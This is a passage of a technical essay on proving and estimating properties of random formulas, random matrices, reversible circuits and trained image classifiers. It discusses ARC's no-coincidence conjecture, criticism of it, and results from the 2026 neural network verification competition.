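5. Add the two equations in each matched pair modulo 2. The shared literals cancel, and the example above leaves x₁ = x₄. A satisfying assignment would have to obey nearly all of these equalities.
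6. Use another eigenvalue to certify that no assignment obeys much more than half of them, which is a contradiction.

Computing an eigenvalue replaces a search through 2^n assignments. Let s be an assignment, written as a vector of n signs, and let A be the symmetric matrix with +1 in the two entries for each pair of variables that an equation sets equal, −1 for each pair that it sets opposite, and 0 elsewhere. Each equation adds 2 to s·As if it holds and subtracts 2 if it fails, so if a fraction 1/2 + ε of the m equations hold, then s·As = 4εm. But s·As is at most λn, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A, so ε ≤ λn/4m. Since the entries of A have random signs, square-root cancellation keeps λ near a constant multiple of √(m/n), and the bound on ε shrinks as m grows.

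Feige and Ofek ran an improved version on a formula with 50,000 variables and 27,335,932 clauses. A refutation required a certain combination of the literal imbalance and two eigenvalues to be below 0.5, and it was 0.497. The formula had about 547 clauses per variable, more than a hundred times as many as it takes to make a random formula unsatisfiable. The program failed on significantly less dense formulas.

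With only 6n clauses, the first step fails. The expected number of matched pairs is then about 4.5, however large n is.

Feige, Kim and Ofek (2006), in *Witnesses for non-satisfiability of dense random 3CNF formulas*, got below n^1.5 clauses by using larger groups of clauses. In each group, every variable appears an even number of times, and the number of negations is odd. If we add up the clauses as XOR equations, the variables cancel and leave 0 = 1, so at least one clause in the group must fail as an XOR equation. The eigenvalue argument limits how many clauses can fail this way under a satisfying assignment. If there are enough groups, and no clause is in too many of them, more clauses must fail than the limit allows, which refutes the formula.

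Most formulas with c·n^1.4 clauses have such a collection. Anyone given the collection can check it quickly, but nobody knows how to find it quickly, and the search that Feige and colleagues describe takes 2^O(n^0.2 log n) steps. *Short Propositional Refutations for Dense Random 3CNF Formulas* (2011) converts these witnesses into short proofs in a standard logical system considerably stronger than resolution. So between n^1.4 and n^1.5 clauses, short proofs exist, but nobody knows how to find them efficiently. Someone who counted only efficiently computed certificates would wrongly conclude that this range has no short proofs.

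The table leaves out constant factors. "Short" means at most a fixed power of n.

| Clauses | For n = 50,000 | Refutations of typical formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 6n | 300,000 | No short ones known; none in resolution |
| n^1.4 | 3.8 million | Short ones exist, but the known search is slow |
| n^1.5 | 11 million | Eigenvalues give one efficiently |
| n²/log n | 230 million | Even resolution has short ones |

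The last row comes from *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF*. For the region below n^1.5, *Strongly Refuting Random CSPs Below the Spectral Threshold* (Raghavendra, Rao and Schramm, 2016) shows that sum-of-squares proofs of higher degree work at lower densities, and that their degree matches the known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors.

The gap may be narrower than the table suggests. *Witness of unsatisfiability for a random 3-satisfiability formula* estimates, using a non-rigorous calculation from statistical physics, that witnesses like those of Feige and colleagues exist above about 19 clauses per variable. If so, the n^1.4 in the second row reflects the limits of current proof techniques. By the same calculation, the approach cannot work at six clauses per variable, and just above the satisfiability threshold, trying every assignment may be the only way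 to refute a formula.

### The largest value of a random quadratic form

A similar gap appears in a problem about real numbers, where we can measure how loose the bound is. Let W be a symmetric n-by-n matrix whose entries above the diagonal are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1/n. The diagonal entries have variance 2/n. The problem is to find the largest value of x·Wx over vectors x whose entries are each 1/√n or −1/√n.

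For n = 10,000, an x chosen without looking at W typically makes x·Wx about 0.014 in size. The maximum over all 2^n sign vectors is close to 1.526, a figure physicists derived from the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of disordered magnets. Adding up the absolute values of all the terms proves an upper bound of about 80. The largest eigenvalue of W gives a far better bound, close to 2, because x has length 1 and so x·Wx cannot exceed that eigenvalue.

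The eigenvalue bound is therefore about 31% too high. Bandeira and colleagues give evidence that no efficient method improves on it. They alter a random W by keeping its eigenvalues but rotating its eigenvectors, so that a hidden sign vector lies nearly in the span of those with the largest eigenvalues. This raises the true maximum to almost 2. Because a valid certificate must hold for every matrix, a method that certified 1.9 for ordinary random matrices would have to return a higher number for the altered ones, so it would detect the alteration. Such a method could also be used to tell whether a set of random vectors was drawn to be nearly orthogonal to some hidden sign vector. Bandeira and colleagues prove that no low-degree polynomial in the vectors' entries can reliably do this.

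The step from low-degree polynomials to all efficient algorithms depends on a conjecture, of which Samuel Hopkins stated a precise general version. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted that version for algorithms somewhat slower than polynomial time, and Mao's *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) refuted the polynomial-time form. Mao constructs random graphs in which every small set of edges looks exactly like coin flips, yet a simple computation of a matrix's rank distinguishes them from truly random graphs, even after some noise is added.

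Mao's graphs have a hidden algebraic structure taken from error-correcting codes, and nobody has found a similar shortcut for W. Bandeira and colleagues' result against low-degree methods still stands, but its extension to every efficient algorithm is now less secure. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Sherrington-Kirkpatrick via Planted Affine Planes* (2020) adds support by proving limits on sum-of-squares certificates for the same problem without using the conjecture. Both results concern how hard it is to compute a certificate, so a short certificate could exist and be hard to find, as with formulas of n^1.4 clauses.

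Finding a good x is much easier than proving that none is better. Rounding the top eigenvector to signs gives about 1.273, and Andrea Montanari devised an efficient algorithm that, under a widely believed conjecture, gets as close to the maximum as one likes. *A CLuP algorithm to practically achieve ∼0.76 SK-model ground state free energy* (2025) reports a practical method that reaches about 0.76 on a scale where the maximum is 0.763. The last two methods produce a nearly optimal vector but no tight certificate that it is nearly optimal.

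### Certifying that random vectors are nearly orthogonal

Here the gap between what is true and what we can efficiently certify grows with the size of the problem. If N random vectors, each with length close to 1, lie in a space of M dimensions and N is larger than M, they cannot all be at right angles, but small groups of them come close. The restricted isometry property makes this precise by requiring that any combination of at most s of the vectors, with weights xᵢ, has a squared length within a fraction δ of Σxᵢ², the value for orthogonal unit vectors. For a fixed δ, random vectors almost surely have this property for s up to about M/ln N.

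The obvious way to certify the property is to compute the inner product of every pair of vectors. For N vectors in M dimensions, the largest inner product has size about μ = √(ln N / M). If s vectors are combined with coefficients xᵢ satisfying Σxᵢ² = 1, the cross terms in the squared length add up to at most μ(Σ|xᵢ|)², which is at most μs. This bound allows for the worst case, in which every inner product has the largest size and an unfavorable sign, so it is useful only for s up to about √(M/ln N). With M = 10,000 and N = 20,000, and ignoring constants, checking pairs certifies the property for groups of about 30 vectors, although it holds for groups of about 1,000.

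For the sizes in between, *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence that certification takes about N^(s²/M) steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. An existing algorithm, which examines every group of about s²/M vectors, takes about this many steps. For s = 300 in the example, the exponent is 9, and N^9 is about 5 × 10^38. Checking every group of 300 would take about N^300 steps, so the algorithm is vastly faster, but it is still too slow to use in practice.

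The evidence again comes from low-degree polynomials, which fail to detect a hidden combination of a few vectors that nearly cancels out. Ding and colleagues wrote before the general conjecture was disproved, and they did not claim that its formal version covered their case. They also cite an earlier result that derives a similar barrier near √M from a different assumption about finding dense regions in graphs, but only for δ shrinking toward zero.

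A designer might avoid certification by choosing the vectors systematically instead of at random, and one could try the same in a network. But nearly all explicit constructions reach only groups of about √M vectors, and the one known exception goes only slightly further.

### Estimating without certifying

An estimator has an easier task than a certifier, because it can be wrong about rare or specially constructed cases. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) describes estimators for several problems of this kind. Each one asks for the average over x of a product

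F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(c_k, x),

where the c's are random. For 3-SAT, x is an assignment, cᵢ is a clause, and F is 1 if x satisfies the clause and 0 if it doesn't. The average is then the fraction of assignments that satisfy the whole formula, and multiplying by 2^n gives the number of solutions.

One could compute the product exactly by multiplying in one clause after another, but a full description of the partial product soon becomes too large. ARC's method instead simplifies the partial product after multiplying in each clause, discarding the information least likely to affect the final average. The remaining clauses are unknown at that point, but their distribution is known, so one can calculate which features of the partial product will matter most on average. The estimator needs only a small average squared error over random formulas, whereas a proof would have to bound the worst-case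 effect of everything it discarded.

ARC reports that its methods roughly match or outperform sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on random 3-SAT and on estimating the volume of the region where many random half-spaces overlap. One of the 3-SAT methods also works for products whose coefficients have arbitrary sizes, as long as their signs are random.

Permanents were harder to estimate. The permanent of an n-by-n matrix is a sum of n! products, each of which takes one entry from every row and every column. If the entries are randomly +1 or −1, any two products are uncorrelated, and it is trivial to match sampling. The products are correlated when the entries are randomly 0 or 1, and there ARC's estimator is still further behind sampling.

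For formulas with six clauses per variable, matching the accuracy of random sampling is a modest achievement. Suppose one such formula had a single solution among its 2^n assignments. A million random samples would almost certainly miss it and give an estimate of zero, and an estimator with similar accuracy could not distinguish this formula from an unsatisfiable one. These methods are good at estimating what fraction of assignments are solutions, but they do not replace a refutation.

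Trained networks are also not random draws. ARC compares its random problems to networks with freshly initialized weights, which need no explanation because they have no structure to point out. Training then selects the weights for what they do, which could create regularities that shorten a proof or correlations that make an estimate inaccurate. ARC hopes to treat a trained network as a random instance of a more complicated architecture, but calls this speculative.

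## Random reversible circuits: does every striking regularity have a reason?

The claim about networks requires that short proofs be scarce and that explanations exist where those proofs are missing. Random formulas offer little evidence about whether such explanations exist. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes they do because of a general view about mathematics, which it turned into a precise conjecture in 2023. Eric Neyman of ARC published the conjecture in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

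### The no-coincidence principle

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that mathematicians are often confident of unproved statements because they rely on a no-coincidence principle: if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. Suppose 11% of the first million decimal digits of π were 3s. Random digits would include about 100,000 3s, give or take 300, so a surplus of 10,000 would be about 33 times the usual deviation. The principle implies that the surplus would have a reason, which might or might not affect later digits, whereas simple extrapolation would predict that the surplus continues. Since nobody has found any reason for π to favor a digit, mathematicians expect its digits to be evenly spread.

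The reason for a regularity need not be a proof. Among the primes up to a given number, slightly more usually leave remainder 3 on division by 4 than remainder 1. Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed this bias in the nineteenth century. The count that naturally balances between the two classes includes primes and, at half weight, squares of primes. Squares of odd primes all leave remainder 1, so that class tends to have fewer primes. This explains the bias, but the known proofs assume strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

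John Conway argued in *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems* that some simple truths may have no proof at all. In one of his examples, an even number 2k becomes 3k, and an odd number 4k + 1 or 4k − 1 becomes 3k + 1 or 3k − 1. Starting from 8, the sequence continues 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34 and seems to grow forever. Even numbers grow by half and odd ones shrink by about a quarter, so if both are equally common, two steps multiply the number by about 9/8 on average. Conway called a statement with this kind of support "probvious". His view is compatible with Gowers's, because we would expect endless growth if even and odd numbers appeared at random, so it isn't a coincidence.

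ARC applies the principle to trained networks, which make far smaller errors on their training examples than networks with random weights do. ARC regards this as a surprising mathematical fact and expects to find the reason in the structure of the weights.

### The conjecture and its coincidence

ARC's conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate sends different inputs to different outputs, so that the whole computation can run backward. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

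- for every C with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

To draw a random circuit, we stack n² layers of n gates. Each layer assigns the 3n wires to its gates at random, three to each gate. We pick each gate uniformly from the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. A commenter on the post pointed out that Toffoli gates, which flip one bit when the other two are both 1, always send all zeros to all zeros. If we used only these gates, no circuit could have P, and the conjecture would be trivially true.

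To see how unlikely P is, treat C as a random permutation of the strings of 3n bits. There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros, and each has a probability of 2^(−n) of producing an output that ends the same way. We therefore expect 2^n violations of P, and the probability of none is about

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 20, the circuit has 60 wires and 8,000 gates. About a million inputs should violate P, and the probability that none does is about 10^(−455,000). There are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of this size, so if the estimate were right for all of them, we would expect none to have P.

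Yet some circuits do have P. If C flips every bit, final zeros become ones and P holds. The probability of drawing NOT gates in one layer and gates that do nothing in all the others is roughly 10^(−37,000), which is far larger than 10^(−455,000). The estimate fails for this circuit because it ignores an obvious structure. ARC conjectures that every circuit with P has some such structure, and that a short advice string can identify it.

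The claim that random circuits resemble random permutations is itself a conjecture, but mathematicians have proved part of it in work that Gowers began in 1996. A random circuit is approximately k-wise independent if its outputs on any k inputs are distributed almost like those of a random permutation. *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (2024) proves that circuits of depth nk², up to logarithmic factors, have this property. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (2025) reduces the dependence on n to √n for wires laid out on a grid.

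Even k = 2 is enough to show that P is rare in circuits of the kind these papers study. The number of violations then has mean 2^n and variance about 2^n, so by Chebyshev's inequality the probability of none is at most about 2^(−n), or one in a million for n = 20. This bound is far larger than e^(−2^n), but the conjecture only requires P to be rare among random circuits.

### Why the advice need not be a proof

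If V had to reject every circuit without P, a string that made it accept would be a proof of P. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = co-NP, which would give every unsatisfiable formula a short refutation in some proof system. This is because, for any formula with n variables, we can build a circuit that divides its 3n bits into three equal blocks, x, y and z, and flips every bit of z unless x satisfies the formula. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when x satisfies the formula. The circuit therefore has P if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable.

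Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think that NP and co-NP differ. ARC's conjecture is weaker than the claim that they are equal, because V may wrongly accept some circuits, as long as few of them are typical random ones. For instance, V could accept any circuit with unusual proportions of gates without determining whether those proportions lead to P.

V cannot avoid accepting some circuits that lack P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. Since the first n bits make no difference, only 2^n cases remain to be checked, each with a probability of 2^(−n) of violating P, so P holds with probability about 1/e, or 37%. When it does hold, the untouched bits may be the only explanation available, so V has to accept on that basis. But the same advice fits the other 63% of such circuits, so V accepts them too. The advice makes a surprising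 property unsurprising without proving it, which is how ARC thinks a heuristic explanation should work.

The 1% tolerance is somewhat arbitrary. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an additional assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. But there is a limit, because if the tolerance fell below one divided by the number of circuits, V could make no mistakes. The existence of a polynomial-time verifier that made no mistakes would imply NP = co-NP.

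### Attempts to test it

ARC began with simpler settings, the first being ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. But V could detect those without advice by running the circuit on a few inputs. Many natural kinds of random circuit are also constant, so a constant output isn't surprising. Reversible circuits avoid both problems, because violations of P are too rare to find by sampling when n is large.

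The principle is provably true for triangles in graphs. If three groups have n points each, and each pair of points from different groups is linked with probability 1/√n, the graph will have about n^1.5 triangles, with a standard deviation of about n^0.75. A graph with slightly more than n^1.75 triangles is at least n standard deviations above average, and some point in it must belong to about n^0.75 triangles, when √n would be normal. The advice can name that point. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to longer polygons and to permanents, but ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to be informative. One reason, given in the informal notes *refuting NCP*, is that triangles can be shown to be present by listing them, whereas P requires that something be absent.

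The evidence for reversible circuits is thin. Neyman reports that when ARC randomly sampled small circuits with P, each had an obvious structure that explained P. But these circuits were too small for P to be very surprising. For n = 3, a random permutation has P with probability about one in 10,000.

*refuting NCP* also tries to build counterexamples from random logical formulas, whose refutations are often exponentially long. It finds that these fail as counterexamples because nearly every random formula above the satisfiability threshold is unsatisfiable, so there is no coincidence to explain, even when the proof is hard. A counterexample would need a property that is nearly impossible by chance but that some circuits have anyway, for no reason that advice could convey.

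Constructing a family of circuits and proving that they all have P would not refute the conjecture either, because that proof could itself serve as the advice, as a commenter noted in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*. Neyman replied that a refutation might still show that every verifier misses some circuit, without identifying it. ARC expects that if the conjecture is true, it probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by luck. The conjecture may therefore be one of Conway's unprovable truths.

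According to ARC, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. If they are right, every efficient verifier either rejects some circuits with P no matter what short advice it receives, or accepts more than 1% of random circuits. ARC says this might lead it to lose faith that networks are explainable and to change its research direction. A proof would be less decisive. It would show that suitable advice exists, but the advice might not describe any recognizable structure and might be infeasible to find.

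### Coincidences without reasons

A critic in the same discussion objected that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than "we checked". Kurt Gödel showed that some short statements have only enormously long proofs, and Stephen Wolfram has argued that simple programs often behave in ways nobody can predict without running them. If an arbitrarily chosen program halts after exactly 100 steps, there may be no further explanation.

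Hilton replies by counting the bits needed to specify a coincidence. Ten bits can distinguish about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten will occur, and none of those needs a reason. The principle applies only when coincidences are much more frequent than this calculation predicts, and ARC chose P so that chance would produce no examples.

The critic answered that any formal system of heuristic arguments would miss some truths, as Gödel showed for systems of proof. But Gödel's theorems concern systems that never prove a falsehood, whereas V may accept circuits that lack P. The objection therefore doesn't apply directly to V, though it is still a good reason to doubt that the principle holds throughout mathematics.

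David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, calls the principle "dubious" in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), but grants that it is plausible. He and his colleagues found simple heuristic explanations for most of the famous theorems and conjectures they examined. The exception that troubles him most is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square array of +1s and −1s in which any two distinct rows have an inner product of zero. The conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by 4, and mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true.

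A naive count suggests the opposite. There are 2^(n²) arrays of size n, but each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of rows meets the condition with probability only about √(2/(πn)). If the pairs were independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices would shrink toward zero as n grew. Algebraic constructions explain why many sizes have one, but Matolcsi knows of no simple reason why all of them should. He writes that ARC has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed its explanation.

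### Reasons that the finished code hides

Obfuscation scrambles a circuit without changing what it computes, and it can hide advice as well as proofs. Most cryptographers believe that it works on any algorithm, including one inside a trained network. For example, someone could take the circuit that flips every bit and apply thousands of small rewrites that each preserve its function. The result would still have P but might look as haphazard as a random circuit.

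The conjecture could still be true, because a record of the rewrites can serve as the advice. But nobody who saw only the final circuit could expect to reconstruct that record. If the structure in a network's weights were equally hard to recover, an explanation would exist, but nobody could expect to find it from the weights alone.

ARC proposes recording the structure while it forms. Mike Winer of ARC describes an observer who would watch training and add whatever the network learned to the advice, from scientific facts to rules of thumb for playing Go. This is harder than recording rewrites. A list of rewrites amounts to a proof because each one leaves the function unchanged, but a training step changes the function, and someone still has to work out what the change accomplished.

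A complete record may also be useless in practice. AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without any human examples, is fully determined by the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. That description is very short, but using it to learn anything about the network means repeating the training. Winer suggests that good advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. Matolcsi adds that if a company only adjusts a network it trained years earlier, ARC will have missed the period when most of the structure formed, and might have to ask the company to start again.

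### Facts that come from the training data

Matolcsi's main worry was what an explanation of a network should include. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. The full reason lies in American political history, which nobody expects to find in the weights, so an explanation has to accept the pairing as a brute fact. But if it can also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it explains nothing that matters. He saw no principled way to separate these cases. He also did not see how an automated search for explanations would avoid wasting effort on connections the network had never learned, such as the one between falling apples and the Moon's orbit.

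Matolcsi thinks ARC's full plan has about zero chance of success, and writes that his former colleagues usually put it at 10–20%. In reply, Hilton conceded that no realistic application could avoid the problem of brute facts.

In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC made a bolder claim in a reply under the same essay. ARC now expects to explain everything about purely computational systems, including how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chances against a given opponent. Only facts about the outside world would count as brute facts, and the explanation would use the simplest ones from which the network's performance follows. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for one explanation of about that length. It would leave out unimportant details, which an estimator would handle by computing for longer. The bolder claim is easier to refute, because ARC could no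 longer blame messy data if it failed to explain a network trained on a purely mathematical task.

Vaintrob's criticism was more fundamental. After about three months at ARC, he thought its project confused logic, which establishes what follows from what, with statistics, which describes populations. He thought the success of probabilistic guesses about primes didn't call for a theory uniting the two, just as the predictable randomness of cats' coats didn't call for a theory of statistics and cats.

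Vaintrob partly changed his mind in 2025, after the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained the no-coincidence principle to him in terms of circuits. Suppose a circuit never outputs a certain string. One possible reason is that outputting it would contradict a theorem. Another is that part of the circuit scrambles its input into 100 random-looking bits, so each try has only a 2^(−100) chance of producing the string. Understanding these reasons takes a proof in the first case and a statistical model in the second, so a complete account of why circuits have surprising properties would need both. Vaintrob still thinks the principle fails in its most general form, because of Gödel's theorems and cryptography, and he would prefer ARC to study particular systems in detail.

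ARC most lacks detailed examples like these. Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial case of identifying structure and using it to correct an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

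## Verifying image classifiers: how bounds loosen and costs grow with size

Random formulas and circuits only partly resemble trained networks. More direct evidence comes from neural network verification, where researchers write programs that prove theorems about particular trained networks. Many of these theorems state that no slight change to a given image alters an image classifier's answer.

A computer stores an image as a list of brightness values. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colors, which makes 3,072 values. We can scale them to lie between 0 and 1. Let x₀ be one such image and ε a small number. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

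margin(x) > 0 for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i,

where the margin is again the score for the correct label minus the best other score. A typical ε is 2/255, or two of the 256 brightness levels. Each value can then take five levels, which gives some 10^2147 images to check. An attack, meaning a search for a change that fools the network, can disprove the claim by finding one bad image, but an unsuccessful attack proves nothing.

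### Interval propagation

The cheapest proof method tracks the range of values that each unit of the network can take:

1. Give each input the range from x₀ᵢ − ε to x₀ᵢ + ε, which has center x₀ᵢ and radius ε.
2. For a unit that computes w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b from inputs with centers cⱼ and radii rⱼ, the new center is Σwⱼcⱼ + b and the new radius is Σ|wⱼ|rⱼ.
3. Where the network applies a ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0, apply it to both ends of the range.
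4. Continue to the last layer. If the right label's lead over every other label has a range entirely above zero, the network is robust at x₀.

This takes about as much arithmetic as running the network twice. The ranges always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide. Suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1, the first layer computes a = x + y and b = x − y, and the output is ReLU(a) + ReLU(b). Both a and b range from −2 to 2, so the method gives an upper bound of 4. The true maximum is 2. The output can't reach 4 because a = 2 requires y = 1 and b = 2 requires y = −1. Interval propagation misses this because it tracks each unit's range separately and ignores that a and b depend on the same inputs.

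### Four layers of 256 units

The looseness of the bounds compounds with depth. We can see how fast in a network without ReLUs that has four layers of 256 units and independent normal weights with mean 0 and variance 1/256, so a typical weight has size 1/16. The question is how far one output can move if each of the 256 inputs changes by at most ε.

If the changes are +ε or −ε at random, each unit in the next layer adds up 256 terms of size about ε/16. The terms partly cancel because their signs are random, so the total is about √256 × ε/16 = ε. The same happens at every layer, so a random change stays about the same size.

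The true worst case depends on P, the product of the four weight matrices. Its entries also have a typical size of 1/16, with an average absolute value of √(2/π)/16, or about 0.05. An adversary who knows P can give each input change the same sign as the corresponding entry, which moves the output by ε × Σ|Pᵢⱼ| ≈ 256 × 0.05ε, or about 13ε.

Interval propagation multiplies the radius by Σ|Wᵢⱼ|, about 12.8, at each layer. After four layers, the radius has grown by a factor of 12.8⁴, or about 27,000.

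| Growth of the change | 1 layer | 4 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random input change | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True worst case | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Interval bound | 13 | 27,000 | 10^11 |

The interval bound is exact for one layer, so nearly all of the looseness comes from composing layers. For each unit in the first layer, some input change moves it by 13ε, but no single change moves all 256 units that far at once with the worst-case signs for the next layer. Interval propagation treats such a change as possible, and does the same at each later layer, so its final bound is about 2,000 times too high.

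The remaining factor of 13 comes from the network's actual behavior, since one input within range moves the output that far. The verifier has to account for that input because the claim covers every input within range. Looseness comes from the proof method, which assumes the worst case for relations between units that it has not examined.

A better method removes the second kind here. It multiplies the output's row of weights backward through the other three matrices, which gives the relevant row of P in about 200,000 multiplications, roughly as many as the interval method needs. The sum of that row's absolute values is the exact answer, so this network has a short, tight proof despite its thousands of cancelling terms. With ReLUs, the matrices no longer multiply into one, because which units pass their values on depends on the input.

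### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

Linear relaxation recovers much of this advantage by trapping each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose interval propagation or some better method has shown that a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and outputs z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and outputs 0. Otherwise its state is undecided, and the output satisfies

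αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. A verifier substitutes these lines backward through the network, choosing the upper or lower line according to the sign of the weight in front of it. The result is a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin, and its minimum over the allowed range is easy to calculate.

In the small example, a and b lie between −2 and 2, so the upper lines are (a + 2)/2 and (b + 2)/2. The y's cancel when the lines are added, leaving x + 2, which is at most 3, so the bound drops from 4 to 3. It is still above 2 because there is a gap between each line and the ReLU. At a = 0, for example, the line gives 1 and the ReLU gives 0. These gaps are error terms like the e's in the general argument against proofs, and the verifier has to count them all against the claim.

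Branch-and-bound closes the gaps by splitting the problem into cases where an undecided unit is either on or off. If a is negative, the first ReLU gives 0 and the line for b gives at most 2. If a is positive, the bound is still 3, so we split again on b. If b is also positive, the output is a + b = 2x, which is at most 2. If b is negative, the output is a, which is also at most 2. Together, the three cases prove that the maximum is exactly 2.

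With k undecided units there can be 2^k cases. A verifier stops splitting a case as soon as its bound is good enough, so it often examines far fewer, but nothing guarantees this. The proof is the record of the cases examined, so its length can grow exponentially with k.

Part of this difficulty lies in the problem itself, not the method. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given claim is NP-complete. Any 3-SAT formula can be written as a network, with an input for each variable and hidden units that test the clauses, so that a violating input exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A violation is easy to check once found, but unless NP equals co-NP, no proof system has a short proof for every network that satisfies its claim. The theorem concerns networks that someone could build, and leaves open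 whether training ever produces such networks.

The same work introduced a solver, also called Reluplex, that extended the standard method for linear inequalities. It lets a ReLU's output be temporarily wrong for its input, corrects these errors, and splits into cases only when it has to. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that many problems need no splitting. Katz and colleagues originally tested the solver on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, and reported that it handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

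### The verification competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a claim and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the claim or finding a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound and adjusts the slopes α to tighten its bounds. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

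Verifiers have become much faster on the problems that Reluplex began with. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, which allows for 2^300 combinations of states. When researchers first tried to verify them, some proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them. These networks are easier to verify because they have just five inputs, so a verifier can also cut the input range into small boxes. Four tools also solved all 100 problems that encode random 3-SAT formulas, though none of the formulas had more than 100 variables.

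Results on image classifiers are more mixed. The limits for VGG-16 and the last row are averages, calculated from the total time allowed.

| Networks | Weights | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
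| Traffic sign networks | 0.9–1.7 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| Networks trained for verifiability | Not listed | 6 minutes | 38 of 60 |

Size alone doesn't predict difficulty. The transformers are the smallest networks in the table, yet α,β-CROWN solved a much smaller share of the transformer problems than of the ResNet problems. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operations, and each kind needs its own relaxation. The designers of the ResNet problems, meanwhile, had used a relaxation method to train those networks. On the traffic sign networks, which round values to +1 or −1, all 36 solutions were counterexamples, and no tool proved any claim. The perfect score on VGG-16 covers only 18 claims, some of which allow changes to just one pixel.

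These figures don't measure the share of all images on which a network is provably robust, because the organizers of the ResNet and transformer problems had removed images that simple relaxation could settle. They also left out of the transformer set images that an attack could break. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool proved more than 123. With so few known counterexamples in the set, a mistake in ACT's remaining proofs would be hard to detect. Elsewhere in the competition, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

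The same function can also be easier or harder to verify depending on how the weights express it. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but has more undecided units. In a competition benchmark built with ReluSplitter, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 problems, but two thirds of the other verifiers entered solved fewer than 80%.

Writing a verifier has become much easier. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with code that Anthropic's Claude Code wrote for two researchers over two months. But the largest network listed is still VGG-16, as it was a year earlier in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). That report described seven tools, and α,β-CROWN also placed first that year.

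### Training networks to be verifiable

Researchers can also train the network to be easier to verify. Certified training minimizes a quantity that includes a bound from interval propagation, so the weights adapt until the bound becomes useful. The four-layer example suggests why this works. Its interval bound was loose because positive and negative weights cancelled across layers, and it would be exact if all the weights were positive. Training on the bound favors weights that rely less on cancellation, though this probably also restricts what the network can learn.

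For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image networks by a current method that mixes the interval bound with training against attacks. He then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
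| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
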